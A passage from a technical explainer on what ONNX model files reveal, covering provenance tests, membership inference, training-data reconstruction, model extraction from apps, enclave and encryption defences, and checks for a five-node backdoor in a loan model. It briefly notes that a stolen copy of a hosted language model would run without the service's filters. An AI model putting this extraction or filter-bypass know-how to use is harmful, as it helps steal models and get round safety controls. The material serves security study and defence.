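The converted copy was better in every case. The paper's headline comparison, 89.03% against 10.23%, comes from only one of the nine models, a general image classifier. The copy reached 89.03% with changes a hundred times smaller, which makes the result more impressive for that model, but changes of that size fooled the sign-language classifier only 0.6% of the time.

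*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, presents the same two numbers as a general comparison and concludes that compiling a model is pointless once an attacker has access to gradients. Getting that access may be the hard part. Zhou and colleagues expect their method to fail on formats that replace recognisable operators with lower-level code, such as models compiled with TVM. Other compiled formats keep more of the original design. Agyemang and colleagues recovered 155 of Apple's compiled models, which have no public decompiler, as packages that standard software could load and run.

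For an ordinary ONNX file, the bank can skip the first conversion. The toy model's Gemm and Relu nodes have direct equivalents in PyTorch, so rebuilding the model by hand would take a few lines of code. The Calibrate operator would be harder to rebuild because the bank can't tell what it does from its name and attributes.

### Detail lost through fusion and quantisation

The file describes the delivered model, which may differ from the one the supplier trained. PyTorch's exporter optimises the graph by default and always performs constant folding, so some changes happen even when the supplier isn't trying to hide anything.

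Fusion can remove information for good. Batch normalisation uses four numbers for each channel: a running mean μ, a running variance v, a multiplier γ and an offset β. For a layer's result y, it computes

γ·(y − μ)/√(v + ε) + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AMD's *ONNX Model Passes* describes a tool that converts this step into a convolution with one weight and one bias per channel:

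weight = γ/√(v + ε)

bias = β − μ·γ/√(v + ε)

Folding batch normalization reduces a mean, variance, multiplier and offset to a weight and a bias, and different sets of the original four values can produce the same two. Ignoring ε, a mean of 3, a variance of 16, a multiplier of 10 and an offset of 0.5 give a weight of 2.5 and a bias of −7. So do a mean of 1, a variance of 4, a multiplier of 5 and an offset of −4.5. The recipient can still copy the model's behaviour but cannot recover the mean and variance that the layer recorded during training.

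Quantisation rounds the weights, so with a scale of 0.02, the bank has an exact copy of the quantised model but knows the company's original weights only to within about 0.01. It can fine-tune from these rounded weights, though it may start with slightly lower accuracy than the company's full-precision model. Quantising the 1.27-billion-parameter language model to 8 bits would roughly halve its file, to 1.27 GB plus the scales, but the number of parameters would stay the same and the tensor shapes would remain visible.

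### What the file leaves out

A complete model is often only part of a product. The recipient may also need steps from the surrounding software to reproduce the supplier's results.

| Missing from the file | Example | How the recipient might fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Code behind a custom operator | The library for Calibrate | Test or decompile the library, if the supplier has delivered it |
| Steps before the graph | Turning "9 years, 3 months" into a number | Ask for the input rules, or try likely ones |
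| Steps after the graph | Sending applicants with close scores to a person | Write new rules |
| Server-side controls | Filters and usage limits on a hosted language model | Build replacements, or run the model without them |
| Most of the source code | Comments and branches that the export did not include | Reconstruct only what the graph does |

The graph can include some preprocessing steps. For example, ONNX Runtime Extensions can put a tokenizer there, which lets the recipient see how the model prepares its text. But a precompiled EPContext node can hide even standard operators.

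The missing parts matter most when someone wants to copy a whole service. A person who took the language model from a company's server would have its weights but might not have its system prompt, the instructions the company adds to every conversation, so their copy could answer the same question differently. The copy would also lack any filter that ran on the server, so it might answer requests that the company's service blocked.

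## What can be inferred about training and origin

A bank that receives a loan model from a loan company as an ONNX file can read its operators, shapes and weights directly. However, the format doesn't require the company to record which model it started from, what data it used or how it ran the training. If the company leaves these details out, the bank has to estimate them, usually by comparing the loan model with others, and the estimate can be wrong.

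A model's documentation often doesn't say what the model was built from. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) examined the descriptions of more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face and found that about 60% of the models had no description or one with no useful information about their ancestry. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) notes that a publisher's name shows who released a model, but not necessarily everything the model was built from.

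### Recurring patterns in the graph

Schulz and Evans (2025), in *ShadowGenes*, describe a HiddenLayer tool that uses a model's graph to identify its architectural family, such as ResNet for images or BERT for text. Models in a family tend to repeat the same group of operators in layer after layer. The tool finds such groups in three steps:

1. It extracts the nodes and their connections and ignores constants.
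2. It joins nodes into blocks. A block is a chain of operators without branches, so it ends where the path splits or two paths meet.
3. It compares the blocks with a library of signatures. Each signature specifies the operators in each block, the connections between blocks and how often the pattern must occur. Wildcards allow for small variations.

The toy model would form a single block, Gemm–Relu–Gemm, which is far too common to identify a family.

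Schulz and Evans tested the tool on ONNX files from the format's public model collection. It identified the correct family for 1,430 of 1,483 models (96.4%) and produced seven false positives. It recognised all 48 VGG models but only 8 of 15 MNASNet models. The overall figure is probably too high, because the team refined the tool's signatures and corrected some family labels while testing on the same collection. The label corrections seem reasonable, since some models filed under a broad heading were ResNets, but testing on a different collection would be fairer.

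Export settings can hide a pattern. ONNX introduced the LayerNormalization operator in opset 17, so a file for opset 16 has to express the same calculation as several simpler operators. Signatures built from newer files missed many older files until Schulz and Evans allowed for the difference. Quantisation could cause similar misses because it adds and replaces operators. However, the method doesn't use the weights, so it works even if the recipient has the `.onnx` file without the external data.

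A matching graph doesn't prove that one model descends from another. Two companies can each train a ResNet from random starting weights and end up with the same graph. In *DeepSeek-R1 Architecture*, Evans (2025) converted the language model DeepSeek-R1 to ONNX and wrote signatures for its unusual features. The signatures matched R1 and its close relative DeepSeek-V3, but none of nearly 50,000 other public models. A company could use them to find out that someone had installed a DeepSeek model without approval, but not which of the two it was.

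### Distances between weights

To test whether one model was derived from another, an inspector has to compare their weights. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so two models trained separately end up with different weights even if their design and data are the same. Fine-tuning usually changes the existing weights only slightly.

Suppose the bank suspects that the loan company fine-tuned a public model of the same shape. The first row of W1 holds the four weights that connect the first input feature to the four hidden units, the numbers in H. This row might look as follows in three models:

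| Model | First row of W1 | Distance from the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 0.80, −0.30, 0.50, 0.10 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.82, −0.31, 0.47, 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Independently trained model | −0.20, 0.60, 0.10, −0.70 | 1.62 |

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For the copy, this is

√(0.02² + 0.01² + 0.03² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.042

The independent model is about 38 times as far away. Four weights could be close by coincidence, but a real comparison covers millions.

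Horwitz and colleagues averaged this distance over all the layers of a model. In a family of 21 models, the average rose almost exactly in line with the number of fine-tuning steps between two models. They then used it to reconstruct whole family trees from weights alone. Their main tests used groups of 105 image models, each containing five families with the same architecture. When every model had been fully fine-tuned, they placed 94% of the parent–child links correctly, including the direction, compared with about 5% for random guessing.

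Fine-tuning with LoRA can leave another sign of descent. LoRA keeps the original matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,048×2,048 matrix and a LoRA rank of 8, this means training 32,768 numbers instead of 4,194,304. If the bank subtracts the parent's matrix from the child's, every row of the result is a combination of the same eight or fewer patterns. Subtracting an unrelated model's matrix would almost certainly not produce this regularity. With this method, Horwitz and colleagues reconstructed every link in a group of models with different LoRA ranks, compared with 78% using ordinary distance.

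These experiments used weights from PyTorch-style models on Hugging Face, not ONNX files. They also needed a collection of related models and had to be told how many families it contained. A bank with a single file would first have to find possible parent models of the same shape.

### Finding the direction of descent

Distance is symmetric, so a close match doesn't show which model came first. Both could also descend from a third model.

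Horwitz and colleagues estimate the direction from kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by outliers. For weights w with mean μ, it is

k = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²

Kurtosis is higher when more of the variance in a model's weights comes from a few extreme values. Four weights of −1 and four of 1 have a kurtosis of 1, and six zeros, one −2 and one 2 have the same variance but a kurtosis of 4. Researchers found that general pre-training tends to raise kurtosis, while fine-tuning for a narrower task lowers it. A fine-tuned child should therefore have a lower value than its parent.

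The inspector has to know which kind of training took place, because the wrong assumption reverses the answer. For five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the researchers treated each new version as further general training and got three of the four links right. *Witness Overlap* (2026) also treats direction as a separate problem, to be solved after identifying the family. Reliable release dates might be an easier way to establish direction.

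### Disguised copies

A supplier can make a copied model look unrelated without changing its outputs. In the toy model, the four hidden units can be in any order, as long as the columns of W1, the biases in B1 and the rows of W2 are all reordered the same way. If someone reverses the order in the fine-tuned copy, the first row of W1 becomes 0.12, 0.47, −0.31, 0.82. Its distance from the public model rises from 0.04 to 1.49, almost as large as the independent model's.

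Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, get round this by multiplying the matrices on either side of the hidden units. If W_in leads into those units and W_out leads out of them, the product is M = W_out·W_in. A reordering P cancels out:

(W_out·Pᵀ)·(P·W_in) = W_out·W_in

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels in the same way.

The method works on residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input. Training gives M large diagonal values in all such networks, even unrelated ones, so the team subtracts the average diagonal value from the diagonal before comparing the two models' matrices. Identical models score 1, and unrelated ones should score close to 0.

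| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Descendant | 0.996 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Descendant | 0.995 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Descendant with much more training | 0.336 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | Independent | 0.0004 |
| Six others | Independent | Within 0.00005 of zero |

The paper says all seven independent models are within 0.00005 of zero. Its results contradict this for OpenLLaMA-7B, but the gap between the groups is still very large. A bigger weakness is that the threshold is based on only seven independent models, which by the paper's formula guarantees only that the chance of a false match is at most one in eight. The two models being compared must also have the same depth and width.

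Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) offer stronger statistical evidence in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. To test whether two models are related, they shuffle one model's hidden units many times and check whether the original order matches the other model better than the shuffled orders do. If the models are unrelated, the original order should match no better than a shuffled one, so its chance of beating all of 99 shuffles is 1 in 100. Using a faster version of this idea, the team compared 21 models of the same shape as Llama-7B and got p-values close to zero for all 69 related pairs, even though one of the models had been trained on 750 billion further tokens. The team also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

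Reordering the hidden units defeats that test too, so Zhu and colleagues built another that first matches the two models' units by their behaviour. It separated the 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones and identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. It lacks the same mathematical guarantee, and the inspector has to run both models on sample text and record their internal values. Both papers used published weights in formats other than ONNX, but the bank could expose an ONNX model's internal values as extra outputs.

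All these tests look for inherited weights, so they can miss distillation, which trains a new model to imitate another's outputs. When Thakur and Khoury trained student models this way from random starting weights, the students scored about 0.002 against their teachers, no higher than unrelated models. If the loan company had copied a competitor by distillation, comparing weights wouldn't reveal it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) instead tests whether two models' outputs agree more often than those of unrelated models. This method was designed to detect fine-tuned descendants, and it needs suitable prompts and unrelated models for comparison.

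In *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) argue that weights, layer names and graphs aren't enough to trace heavily customised models to their base models. In their example, a drone's object detector scored 0.82 for similarity to its base model, YoloV5, when they compared only graphs and weights, and 0.94 when they included the program code. They correctly traced all 21 models they tested, but they recovered the code from the memory of a running system, which someone with only an ONNX file can't do.

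### Quantisation and export

Rounding the weights removes small differences first. In the toy example, the copy's four weights range from −0.31 to 0.82. Rounding them to 256 evenly spaced levels across that range, as 8-bit quantisation might, would move the row by at most 0.004. With only 16 levels, as in 4-bit quantisation, the row could move by up to 0.075. That is much less than the distance of 1.62 to an unrelated model, but more than the 0.042 that fine-tuning added. After 4-bit quantisation, the bank could still recognise the family but might not be able to tell the parent from the child.

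When Horwitz and colleagues quantised half of their models to 8 bits, the share of correct links fell only from 89% to 88.3%. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, copies quantised to 8 and 6 bits scored at least 0.999. In *Who Built This Model?* (2026), a coarse measure of shared ancestry stayed above 0.99 at both 8 and 4 bits, while a finer measure stayed high at 8 bits but dropped at 4.

Some fingerprints are more sensitive to numerical precision. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) identifies a model by how it continues a repeated token. At 4 bits, the match with the original fell to 0.0098, and the paper limits its claim to full-precision models. Even reading the same weights at 16 bits instead of 32 changed 2% of the results for one model and 80% for another.

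Export can cause larger differences than rounding because it can transpose matrices and fold batch normalisation, so the weights no longer match those in a PyTorch file. The bank should export the suspected parent with the same tool and settings before comparing the two models. If a supplier delivers a quantised model, the bank should first convert the stored integers back to floating-point numbers.

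### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a particular record tries to determine whether the supplier used it to train the model. If the loan company trained only on people who had defaulted, for example, a positive result would reveal that the person in the record had defaulted.

The usual clue is the model's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, the loss is −ln(p). Models often have a lower loss on records they trained on, but some records are easy for any model. An attacker can allow for this with reference models, trained on similar data without the record:

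| Applicant | Probability from the loan model | Probability from reference models | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

B is the better candidate for a training record because the loan model performs much better on it than reference models that were not trained on it. The loan model is more confident about A than about B, but so are the reference models.

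Training the reference models requires suitable data and computing power. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) distinguishes methods that use reference models from those that rely only on patterns in the target model's own probabilities.

Even when a method has a low false-alarm rate, most of the people it flags can be people who were not in the training data. Suppose the bank tests 10,000 people, 500 of whom were in the data. A method that finds 10% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 50 members and 95 non-members, so about two in three of its flags would be wrong. Average accuracy doesn't show this, so *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) measures how many members an attack finds at fixed false-alarm rates, including 1%.

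Sources disagree about how much white-box access helps membership inference. According to *LeakBoost* (2026), attacks that use weights, internal values and gradients typically have stronger signals. According to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), attacks that only query the model are nearly as effective, because the best strategy depends mainly on the loss. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports that an attack using only a language model's text matched or outperformed leading white-box attacks. That attack checks how much of a text the model reproduces, and it worked less well on newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o.

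The main advantage of having the ONNX file may be the ability to compute an exact loss for as many records as one likes. A hosted service might return only a decision or some text and limit the number of queries. If the loan model's graph ended in a plain "approve" or "refuse", the bank could still make it output the scores from before that step. Quantisation might obscure a difference as small as applicant A's, but one as large as B's would be more likely to remain detectable.

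### Reconstructing training data

Reconstruction attacks try to recover training records from the weights, without a list of candidates. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) recovered a significant share of the training images from some small image classifiers. These were two-class models made of fully connected layers, like the toy model's Gemm nodes.

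The attack relies on a theory about where training ends up. Under certain conditions, the total change in the weights, Δθ, is approximately a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training record:

Δθ ≈ α₁·∇f(x₁) + α₂·∇f(x₂) + … + αₙ·∇f(xₙ)

Here ∇f(x₁) measures how the model's output for the first record changes when each weight changes slightly. The attacker searches for records x and multipliers α that make the two sides match.

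In a linear model without a bias, this gradient is the record itself. If a single record moved the three weights by (2, 4, 6), it must have been a multiple of (1, 2, 3). If two records moved them, they could have been (1, 0, 3) and (1, 4, 3), or any of infinitely many other pairs with the same sum. A larger network gives the attacker more equations, but the toy model has only 26 parameters, too few to determine the 30,000 input numbers of 10,000 applicants.

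Wynne (2025) notes in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* that training data cannot be reconstructed perfectly if the model depends only on a summary of the data that loses information. For example, a model that used only average income could not distinguish incomes of 30,000 and 50,000 from 35,000 and 45,000.

Haim and colleagues' method also needed networks whose weights started out very small. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) removed this requirement for networks trained with weight decay and handled more than two classes. It recovered data from models trained on 5,000 examples, five times the earlier maximum. It left convolutional networks, text and tabular data, such as loan applications, for future work.

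*No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) shows that very different datasets can satisfy the attack's equations equally well. When the researchers started the search far from the real training data, the results were further from it too. An attacker may therefore need to know roughly what the records look like, for example that they are photographs of faces.

*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows Δθ, the difference between the weights before and after training. It also assumes that all records have the same length when treated as vectors. An ONNX file normally contains only the final weights, but if the bank worked out that the company had fine-tuned a public model, it could subtract that model's weights to get Δθ. The method's other conditions would still have to hold, and 4-bit quantisation could erase changes as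 small as those in the toy example.

These papers show that training data can be reconstructed from a network's parameters. They do not demonstrate this on delivered ONNX files, and they give little reason to think that a bank could recover loan applications from an ordinary commercial model.

### Accuracy and training settings

*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) tested whether a model's accuracy could be estimated without running it. The researchers trained 120,000 small convolutional networks on four image datasets, then trained a second model to predict each network's accuracy from simple statistics of its weights. The predictions explained more than 98% of the variation in accuracy. The second model could also rank networks trained on a dataset that was not used to train it.

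A later paper, *A Case for Dataset Specific Profiling* (2022), notes that this result came from a small four-layer design. The bank would have to train many comparable networks with known accuracy before it could predict the loan model's accuracy this way. If it has labelled applications, measuring the accuracy directly would be much easier.

In a 2020 study cited by Horwitz and colleagues, Eilertsen and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a network's training settings from its weights. An inspector using this approach would need a collection of reference networks with known settings. Reading settings that AiSPY had hidden in the weights is a different task, because the attacker chooses the encoding in advance.

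The size of the training dataset is harder to determine. Accuracy is a poor guide to it, because a small set of carefully checked applications could produce a model as accurate as one trained on a much larger set with many errors.

Weight statistics can also mislead. If the company multiplied W1 and B1 by 10 and divided W2 by 10, the toy model would return the same scores, but each layer's average weight size would change tenfold. Folding batch normalisation during export also changes the weight statistics, so a predictor trained on PyTorch weights could give the wrong answer for an ONNX version of the same model. The bank would need to export its reference models the same way, and would still have to allow for a supplier that had rescaled the weights.

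## Hiding a model from its recipient

It is hard for a supplier to deliver a working model and keep it secret, because the bank's server can't multiply by W1 unless it has W1 in some usable form. ONNX provides no encryption, but the supplier can still make the model harder to copy. How much harder depends mostly on who controls the machine that runs it.

### Following an encrypted file

Suppose the loan company encrypts the toy model and delivers it with a small program that decrypts the file and runs it in ONNX Runtime. The bank's administrators control the server, so they can read its disk and the memory of its programs.

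| Stage | What happens | What the bank could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The encrypted file sits on the bank's disk | Its name and size |
| Key delivery | The program contains the key or fetches it from a licence server | The key |
| Decryption | The program writes the decrypted bytes to memory | The complete ONNX file |
| Session creation | ONNX Runtime parses the bytes and optimises the graph | The graph and weights, perhaps rearranged |
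| Inference | The kernels compute H, A and S | The weights and all intermediate results |

Encryption works well before the program starts. Someone who steals a backup disk or intercepts the delivery gets nothing useful without the key. A licence server also lets the company withhold the key from a customer who hasn't paid. But once the program starts, the model is unencrypted in the bank's memory.

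A large model's weights may be in a separate file, which the program also has to decrypt. Writing the decrypted weights to disk, even briefly, would expose them to anyone who can read the folder.

### Models taken from protected apps

Sun, Sun and colleagues tested how well such protection worked in phone apps in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020). They collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese markets and found 1,468 that stored machine-learning models on the phone. The models were unencrypted in 602 of those apps (41%).

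For the rest, the team ran the apps on its own phone and looked for decrypted models in memory. It usually looked just before an app released a model's memory, because by then the app had decrypted the whole model. The team recognised models by words such as "conv1" and "relu", by the way a Protocol Buffers message begins, or by a block of memory the same size as the encrypted file. ONNX files are also Protocol Buffers messages, and they still contain operator names such as Relu after a supplier has renamed every node.

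The paper reports extracting models from 66% of the protected apps in its abstract, but from 43%, or 347 apps, in its introduction. Subtracting 602 from 1,468 leaves 866 protected apps, and 347 is 40% of those, so the lower figure is easier to defend. The 347 apps shared only 18 different models. One encrypted model for checking that a face belongs to a live person appeared in 81 apps, so a single extraction can expose many products.

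Those apps are now old, but later tools automated more of the work. According to *NeuroDeX*, a tool called DeMistify extracts models from apps together with the code that uses them, and ran 82.73% of the models. An attacker who reuses the app's own code may not need to understand the model's file format.

Other attacks try to infer a model from power use, timing, or traffic between parts of the hardware. These have been much harder to reproduce. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in an earlier survey also titled *SoK*, listed 14 such attacks and reproduced two. Of the rest, eleven had no public code, and one had public code that they could not get to work. By contrast, they reproduced three of the four attacks that start by unpacking an app.

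*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports that a large study extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. The model count may be a mix-up, because Nayan and colleagues give 16,500 as the number of apps in a 2019 study that yielded 211 models.

### Changing what the file shows

A supplier can also make the decrypted file harder to understand.

| Measure | What it hides | What the bank can still do | Main cost |
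|---|---|---|---|
| Removing names and metadata | Source code, project names and hints about the design | Read every operator, shape and weight | Harder debugging |
| Obfuscating the graph | The original layout and the purpose of each part | Copy and run the whole file | Extra computation |
| Custom operator with private code | The calculation inside the operator | Copy the library or try to decompile it | A library for each platform, which the bank must trust as native code |
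| Precompiled format | Operators and connections, and often weights | Copy the file to compatible hardware | A new version for each type of device |

None of these measures stops the bank from using a second copy, which is why Sun and colleagues did not count obfuscation as protection.

The 2026 survey *SoK* describes a prototype called ModelObfuscator, which renames parts of a model, hides its parameters, disguises its structure, and adds extra connections and layers. Later research found that it was still vulnerable. Some disguises would fail as soon as the model was loaded. For example, if the company stored W1 as the sum of two random-looking matrices, W1 would not appear in the file. But both matrices are constants, so ONNX Runtime's constant folding would add them during loading, and W1 would then be in memory.

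Compiling a model removes more information, though the amount varies by format. Agyemang and colleagues recovered 155 of 855 compiled Apple models, a set that included copies of the same model from different devices. Only 166 of the 855 contained a readable program in Apple's intermediate language, and the team's method converted none of the rest. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes another tool, REDLC, that turned models compiled with TVM back into trainable ones. REDLC recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy. A private design with unusual operators could be harder to recover.

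### Secure enclaves

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area that the processor protects from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel's version is SGX. An enclave could hide the loan model from the bank's administrators even though they own the server, because the program decrypts the file only inside the enclave.

In early work, Lee, Kuvaiskii and colleagues ran unmodified PyTorch programs inside SGX and kept the model parameters and inputs encrypted outside it (*Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in Untrusted Clouds Made Simple*, 2020). However, PyTorch is large, and older SGX processors have very little protected memory.

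*InferONNX* (Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis, 2025) uses a smaller engine, tract, which takes up about 46 MB. It is designed for a host whose owner may try to read both the supplier's model and the client's data. The supplier sends the model over an encrypted connection to a server program inside the enclave. The program encrypts the model again and stores it on the host's disk. When a client asks for a result, the program loads the model into the enclave, decrypts it, runs it and returns the output.

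The test machine's enclave had about 100 MB of usable memory, and InferONNX's software took 59 MB of that. Anything that didn't fit had to move in and out of ordinary memory, with encryption each time. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis therefore cut each ONNX graph into partitions. Starting from the last operator, they added up estimated memory use and began a new partition whenever the total would exceed the limit. Each particularly demanding operator got its own partition. The enclave then loaded and ran the partitions in order.

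| Model | File size | Partitions | Speed-up from partitioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | 4.8 MB | 3 | Almost none |
| DenseNet121 | 31.2 MB | 31 | 1.46× |
| Inception V3 | 90.9 MB | 23 | 2.64× |
| EfficientNet V2 | 451 MB | 77 | 4.04× |

The paper gives a maximum overhead of 3.65×, for EfficientNet V2, but this assumes that the decrypted model is already in memory. Reading and decrypting the file for each request made large models a further 3.84 to 6.2 times slower. EfficientNet V2 took about 1.3 seconds without protection. With the further 6.2× slowdown, it would take about 28 seconds if the whole model ran in the enclave, or about 7 seconds if it were partitioned.

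The method would struggle with the 1.27-billion-parameter language model from the earlier example. At 16 bits, the model's embedding alone takes up 131 MB, more than the entire enclave, and InferONNX cannot split a single operator. Newer SGX processors allow much more memory, but Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis say they protect only partly against physical attacks, which matters here because the bank has the machine in its building. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from SGX by observing timing and cache use. InferONNX handles one session at a time to reduce this risk, which would be a serious limit for a busy bank.

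### Partly shielded models

Ordinary enclaves also can't easily use graphics processors, and Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the apps with on-device models used one. In *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2019), inference in an enclave was up to 321 times slower than on a graphics processor alone. Keeping only the first layers in the enclave and running the rest on the graphics processor reduced the slowdown to about 50 times. This split was meant to protect users' inputs, but a supplier can split a model in the same way to protect selected weights.

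The host can read whatever runs outside the enclave. Some designs therefore disguise the weights outside the enclave and keep the information needed to undo the disguise inside it. As *SoK* explains, an attack called ArrowMatch defeats lightweight disguises on language models by comparing the directions of the disguised weights with those of a public model.

A small example shows why this can work. In the earlier comparison of models, the fine-tuned copy's first row was 0.82, −0.31, 0.47, 0.12. Suppose the company multiplies it by a secret factor of 10 and shuffles it among other rows. Multiplication changes the row's length but not its direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for a perfect match:

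cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖·‖b‖)

The disguised row scores 0.999 against the public model's first row, while the independent model's row scores −0.38. An attacker who finds this match can estimate the secret factor from the ratio of the two rows' lengths, about 10.07, and recover the values 0.81, −0.31, 0.47 and 0.12. The attack works only because the supplier started from a public model, as many do.

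*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) examines the security of these split designs. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis summarise TEESlice, which is designed to counter attackers who know the public model. The split is planned before training, so the privacy-sensitive weights stay in the enclave from the start.

### Computing on encrypted inputs

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If E encrypts a number and D decrypts it, the system has an operation ⊕ for which

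D(E(2) ⊕ E(3)) = 5

and another that does the same for multiplication.

*HE-MAN* (Nocker, Drexel and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that runs ONNX models this way. The owner keeps the model in unencrypted form, and the system encrypts the customer's data. In the loan example, the company would first use the model and some sample data to choose encryption settings. The bank would create its keys from those settings, keep the secret one and encrypt an applicant's figures. The company would then run the model on the encrypted figures and return encrypted scores that only the bank could read.

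HE-MAN has two versions, built on different encryption libraries. The TenSEAL version can only add and multiply, so it replaces ReLU with a polynomial approximation. The Concrete version can compute ReLU with a kind of encrypted lookup table, which is more accurate but usually slower. The times below are for one input on an eight-core desktop processor.

| Network | Accuracy without encryption | Concrete | TenSEAL |
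|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoNets (digits) | 97.5% | 96.8%, 112 s | 92.4%, 8 s |
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 99.1% | 98.4%, 1,672 s | 78.9%, 236 s |
| Last part of MobileFaceNets (faces) | 99.0% | 97.0%, 68 s | 97.2%, 196 s |

LeNet-5 has 61,706 parameters, and the more accurate version took almost 28 minutes to read one digit. The whole face model was too complex to run under encryption, so the customer would have to run the first part unencrypted on its own machine. That would give the customer much of the model the supplier wanted to hide.

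Nocker and colleagues assume that both sides follow the protocol but may try to learn from what they receive. The TenSEAL settings reveal a little about the model, such as the maximum number of successive multiplications. They leave out attacks that use a model's answers to copy it. They cite faster methods in which both sides compute together. One of these, Cheetah, ran a network similar in size to LeNet-5 in 3.55 seconds, but such methods require the customer to know the model's structure.

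### Keeping the model on a server

If hiding the model from the bank matters most, the company can keep it on its own server and skip homomorphic encryption. This is fast and hides the file completely, but the company sees every applicant's data, and the bank can't score anyone when the connection fails.

The bank could still try to copy the model by collecting its answers. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2024) found that success depends mainly on whether the attacker has data similar to what the model normally handles, and much less on how well the attacker chooses queries. A bank with years of real loan applications has such data, so it is unusually well placed to copy the model.

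The toy model would be easy to copy. Its scores follow a linear formula wherever the same hidden units stay above zero. Four hidden units can divide the space of three inputs into at most

1 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 15 regions

and four well-chosen inputs determine the formula in each region. Sixty exact answers could therefore be enough, if the bank knew where the regions were. A server that returned only "approve" or "refuse" would reveal far less.

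### Secrecy against inspection

The loan company has good reasons to hide the model. A competitor with a copy would avoid the cost of developing one, and a dishonest applicant with access to the weights could work out which answers to change. Each bank that holds a readable copy is another place someone could steal it from.

The bank would lose money if the model contained the five-node backdoor. It could find the extra nodes in a readable file, but if the model ran in an enclave or on a remote server, it could only send inputs and look at the answers. It would need 11.6 million random inputs for an even chance of hitting a three-value trigger, which would take almost three years at HE-MAN's fastest time of 8 seconds per input.

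Schulz and colleagues point out that neither system deals with this danger. HE-MAN assumes the model's graph is trustworthy, and InferONNX assumes the file is authentic. InferONNX limits what a hostile model can do, since tract runs only the operators it supports, but the five-node backdoor uses only standard operators.

If an honest supplier obfuscates a model by filling its graph with pointless-looking layers to confuse thieves, a reviewer can't easily tell those layers from an attacker's. Schulz and colleagues, for example, say they disguised their trigger check as matrix multiplication to make it harder to spot.

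The company's interests conflict with the bank's only when the company wants to hide the model from the bank itself. Encrypting the file during delivery and storage keeps outsiders from reading it, and the bank can still inspect the model if it holds the key. Cleaning the metadata causes no conflict either.

### Attestation and outside audits

One possible compromise is to let someone else inspect the model and then prove that the bank's server is running the version they inspected. Enclaves can supply part of the proof through remote attestation. The processor measures the program as it loads into the enclave and signs the result, so a remote party can check which program is running.

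Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis describe attestation only for clients that run in an SGX enclave themselves. The loan company would need it in the other direction, to confirm that the bank's machine has a genuine enclave before releasing the model. An arrangement that also served the bank could work as follows:

1. The company gives the readable model to an auditor whom both sides trust.
2. The auditor examines it and signs a report with a cryptographic hash that covers the graph, the weights and any operator libraries.
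3. The company sends the encrypted model to the enclave, where an agreed program decrypts it, computes the hash and refuses to run anything that doesn't match the report.
4. The bank uses attestation to confirm that this program, including the check, is the one running.

Neither InferONNX nor HE-MAN includes such an audit. In HE-MAN, the bank cannot confirm which model the company used, so the company could pass an audit with one model and answer requests with another.

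Attestation identifies a program but does not establish whether a model is safe. If the auditor misses a backdoor, the enclave will run the backdoored model. The audit also gives another party a readable copy of the file, and any change to the model, even a new export of the same weights, requires a new report.

The company and the bank could rely less on the auditor by running an automatic checker inside the enclave and releasing only its verdict. For example, the Batch Isolation Checker could report whether the hidden graph keeps users' data separate. The company and the bank would have to agree on the checker's code beforehand, because a checker that could print any tensor would expose the weights to the bank.

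## Checking a file before running it

Few banks will have an outside auditor or an enclave, so most have to check a delivered model themselves. Several tools can help, but each checks only part of what makes a model safe.

Suppose that while the loan model is being sent to the bank, someone adds the five nodes that raise the approval score whenever the third feature is 7.

| Check | Question it answers | Result for the altered model |
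|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole file | Are these the bytes the company sent? | Fails |
| Hash of the original weights | Are W1, B1, W2 and B2 unchanged? | Passes |
| ONNX checker | Does the file obey the format? | Passes |
| Scanner | Does the graph contain a known suspicious pattern? | Depends on the scanner |
| Graph comparison | What differs from a trusted copy? | Shows five extra nodes |
| Tests | What does the model do with chosen inputs? | Passes, unless an input has a 7 |
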